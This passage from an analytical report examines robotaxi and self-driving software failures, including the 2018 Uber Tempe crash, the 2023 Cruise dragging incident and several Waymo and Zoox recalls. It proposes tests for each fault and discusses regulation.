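Public documents rarely contain enough information to answer all four questions. Investigators publish second-by-second logs for a few crashes, but for most faults the main first-hand account is a recall notice in which the company describes the defect in a sentence or two. Waymo's notice to NHTSA about the utility pole lists the cause as "NR" (not reported). The companies don't state in any of the recall notices discussed here whether the faulty part was learned or hand-written.

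A company may also leave out the most important fact when it tells officials about a crash. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what officials were told. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff relied on a video to show the dragging and didn't point it out, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*.

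### Tempe, 2018: labels that kept changing

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
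| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software mispredicted her path. Whenever it changed an object's label, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A straight line through her recorded positions would have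 shown her walking into the car's path.

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. It relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

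A rough calculation shows how much that rule affected the pedestrian's chance of survival. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. It hit her at 63 kilometres per hour. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 kilometres per hour. The pedestrian fatality formula used earlier for the label-error calculation gives a 22 per cent chance of death at 63 kilometres per hour and about 1 per cent at 28. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under that limit, the impact speed falls only to about 56 kilometres per hour and the chance of death to 13 per cent. An engineer might set such a limit for a smooth ride without seeing it as a decision about a pedestrian's life.

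Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it doesn't show that Volvo's system would have recognised a woman with a bicycle in the dark.

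The lost history and the delayed braking resulted from design rules. The NTSB describes how the software combined data from three kinds of sensor to choose a label, but doesn't say whether a learned network made that choice.

A test that gave the pedestrian one wrong label for the whole scene would have missed this fault, because the software lost her tracking history when her label changed. A tester would need to keep her true position, change the label every few frames, and compare the predicted path with the path predicted when the label stays the same. Unlike missed detections, which do more damage the longer they last, the wrong labels did damage here because they kept changing. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times without exposing the fault. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard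 as its limits allow even when it can't prevent the collision.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision with the wrong label

In the Cruise case, the software misclassified a collision with a pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from Quinn Emanuel's report and a technical study by the engineering firm Exponent. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It stopped because it detected a problem with its own motion, not because it had detected her.

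The car moved off because its software had recorded a side collision. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a light impact to the door. The software had lost track of the woman before the impact and didn't recognise her afterwards, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

Koopman's timeline includes an earlier choice that has had less attention. Before the Nissan hit her, the woman crossed the Cruise car's lane, and during those 2.6 seconds the car more than doubled its speed. California law requires drivers to slow down for a person in a crosswalk. A learned component had predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. This is the only point in these cases where the documents identify a learned component.

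Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points out that the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. Koopman's argument is stronger, because the car did not need to predict the collision to stop in time. The Nissan hit the woman in view of the car's camera, 2.1 seconds before she entered the car's lane. At the speed the car was going, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in just over a second.

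To test for the second movement, a tester could simulate a collision that leaves a person under the car, and run it with the correct label, with the label "side impact", and with the person deleted from the object list. The tester would also need a different measure of harm, because the formula in EthicAR and the Geisslinger planner depends on the change in speed at impact. With EthicAR's published constants, a change of 12 kilometres per hour gives a harm of about 0.02, hardly more than for no collision. A planner using this formula would therefore put little penalty on driving off with someone trapped underneath.

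A similar fault appeared at another company 19 months later. In May 2025 a person on an electric scooter hit a stationary robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, and fell beside it. The car then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers 270 vehicles that, when stopped or barely moving, could lose track of a person lying right next to them. A test based on the Cruise crash, with the person beside the car instead of under it, might have revealed this fault before the collision.

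### Phoenix, 2024: a pole with a low damage score

Waymo's utility pole is the nearest public case to a fault in ranking objects by harm. According to the company's notice to NHTSA, a collision could occur only if four things were true together:

- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
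- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

A tester who started from an ordinary street and changed one condition at a time would never have seen the crash. Four true-or-false conditions make 16 combinations, and only one is dangerous. Running all 16 in simulation takes little effort, provided the tester knows that the damage score exists. The notice doesn't include how the software calculated the score or whether a person could ever receive a low one. The tester should therefore compare the scores for a pole, a cardboard box and a person, each placed in the same spot.

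Waymo changed both the software and the map. With a hard edge on the map, the car should avoid the pole even if the score is still wrong, so a clean record afterwards doesn't prove that the scoring improved.

### Austin, 2025 and 2026: a correct stop, then a wrong start

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, attributes this to software that avoids holding up priority vehicles, including buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

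That feature had been present for some time but caused this behaviour only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Based on the new predictions, the software judged that the car was blocking the bus. A developer who tested only the changed parts could have found the new predictions satisfactory and missed the fault. Developers can catch such faults by keeping a library of scenes with known good choices and rerunning all of it, through to the car's final choice, after every change to perception or prediction.

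Waymo finished updating its cars in mid-November 2025, but the violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

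In this case the car was right to hesitate, and a person supplied the label error. A human answer is an input to the software and can be wrong like any other, though few testers would think of it as a sensor. Testers can inject wrong answers at a realistic rate and check whether the car still acts on them when its cameras show flashing lights.

It is unclear whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers around school buses. Its cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo told CBS News it was confident that its cars did better than people, and mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.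 The raw counts can't settle this, since a city has far more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, counted in the same way for both.

### Water, roadworks and smoke in 2026

Three recalls involve scenes that a map or a standard list of objects doesn't capture well: flooding in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), motorway roadworks in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and smoke in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

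| Hazard | Vehicles | What the software recognised | What the car did | A test for this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 3,791 | Water that might be impassable | Slowed down but drove on | Make the water deeper and check that the car stops |
| Motorway roadworks | 3,871 | Sometimes not the roadworks | Drove in at speed, in some cases between cones | Give the planner a correct label and see whether it still enters |
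| Heavy smoke | 105 | Not the smoke | Entered a fire scene, braked hard and stopped | Reduce visibility in steps and record the car's speed |

On the flooded road, the car's decision changed too little. The car had the right information, so it would have passed a test that only injected sensor errors. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This protects people but does not fix the decision itself, and NHTSA wrote in its recall letter that the permanent remedy was still under development.

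The roadworks recall comes closest to a fault in weighing dangers. Waymo attributes the fault to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the roadworks, or to both. Waymo doesn't identify those hazards in the notice, but a planner that puts avoiding a nearby lorry ahead of avoiding a line of cones, for example, may be right in most traffic and wrong when workers are behind the cones. Seven cars drove into roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, which shows how a fault repeats across a fleet.

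Zoox's analysis found no other event like the one in the smoke, and NHTSA recorded that the company updated the software. Finding only one such event with 105 cars on the road is weak evidence that the scene is rare.

A Waymo car struck a schoolchild in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The collision can't yet be classified because the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

### Whether an uncertain car should simply stop

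A common proposal is that a car should stop and wait for help when it doesn't understand a scene. The Cruise dragging case is the best argument for this. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a longer 2024 analysis, concludes that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. The wait would have been short, because in Koopman's timeline remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact and could see that the car had hit someone. By then, however, the car was already pulling over.

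Stopping can harm people outside the car. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses, FreightWaves reports. She described cars stopping in front of fire stations and freezing at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. Those examples concern fire crews, but a car that froze in front of an ambulance would delay a patient in the same way. In July 2026 the top US road-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

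A fault can also stop many cars at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. It also cites TechCrunch's reporting that sudden stops gave Waymo and Zoox test drivers sprains and whiplash. As Chan and colleagues argued, a needless stop may do much less harm than overlooking a person, but injuries from such stops accumulate over millions of miles.

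Fixing one of these problems can cause the other. Uber's software delayed braking to avoid needless stops, and Waymo's pulled away from school buses to avoid blocking them. If a developer makes cars more likely to move so that they don't block fire engines, the change could lead to another crash like Cruise's.

The sensible rule depends on what the car is unsure about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has just been in a collision and moving would cause a harm of 0.5 to anyone underneath. If waiting a minute for a remote worker adds an expected harm of 0.001 to others, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 0.2 per cent. If a fire engine is behind the car and waiting adds an expected harm of 0.02, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. The planner compares two paths in the same way, and here staying put is one of the options. Tests should therefore cover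 stopping like any other choice, including where the car stops, how long it stays and who can tell it to move.

### Why a low crash rate doesn't rule out these failures

At least one fleet's average record looks good. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog. Engadget gives the institute's figure as roughly 65 per cent. Waymo claims a 94 per cent reduction in accidents with serious injuries. Engadget also reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, so Waymo's result doesn't extend to every company.

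Robotaxis can crash much less often than human drivers and still fail in new ways. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance and the robotaxis have 32, including five of a kind that hardly any human driver would cause. The robotaxis would have 68 per cent fewer crashes, but those five would still warrant a recall.

Many of the failures in this section also don't appear in the crash count. The cars that passed school buses in Austin hit nobody, and a car that blocks a fire engine may not hit anything. The count doesn't separate software versions either, although a single release introduced the fault with school buses.

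A large fleet also regularly meets scenes that any one driver would rarely see. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, and inferred from this that earlier incidents like the reported school-bus violation were likely. At that rate, the fleet would meet a scene that occurs once in ten million miles about ten times a year, while a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once in a thousand years. The cars also run much the same software, so if one handles the scene badly, the others probably will too.

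The crash figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars prevent many ordinary collisions. They provide little evidence about how the software chooses between people in the rare scenes where an ethical component would matter most, because those scenes make up so few of the miles driven.

### What regulators require

US regulators have mostly acted after failures. The recall system requires companies to report and fix safety defects, and NHTSA can then check whether a fix works. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents came after the company said its fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

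The United States has no federal performance test yet for how an automated car behaves in exceptional situations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them. In July 2026 NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency aims to finish broader competency standards before the current presidential term ends. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including the ban on bias by personal characteristics described earlier.

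The Streetsblog opinion piece proposes that the American standards require manufacturers to list the situations in which ordinary driving rules conflict with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or the safety of people outside the car. Manufacturers would then demonstrate what the car does in each situation, and what happens when its confidence drops. The piece argues that regulators could judge this behaviour without reading all the software.

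This would cover the smoke, the roadworks and the flooded road reasonably well, if the manufacturer thought to list them. It would be less likely to cover the utility pole, where the scene looked ordinary until four conditions coincided. Regulators could add their own scenes and keep them secret, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues advise for audits.

The article also recommends defined limits on what remote workers may authorise, with a log of each action. For the January school bus incident, a useful log would include the question the car sent, the images the worker saw and the time they had to answer. Without those details, an investigator couldn't tell a careless answer from a reasonable one based on a poor view of the bus.
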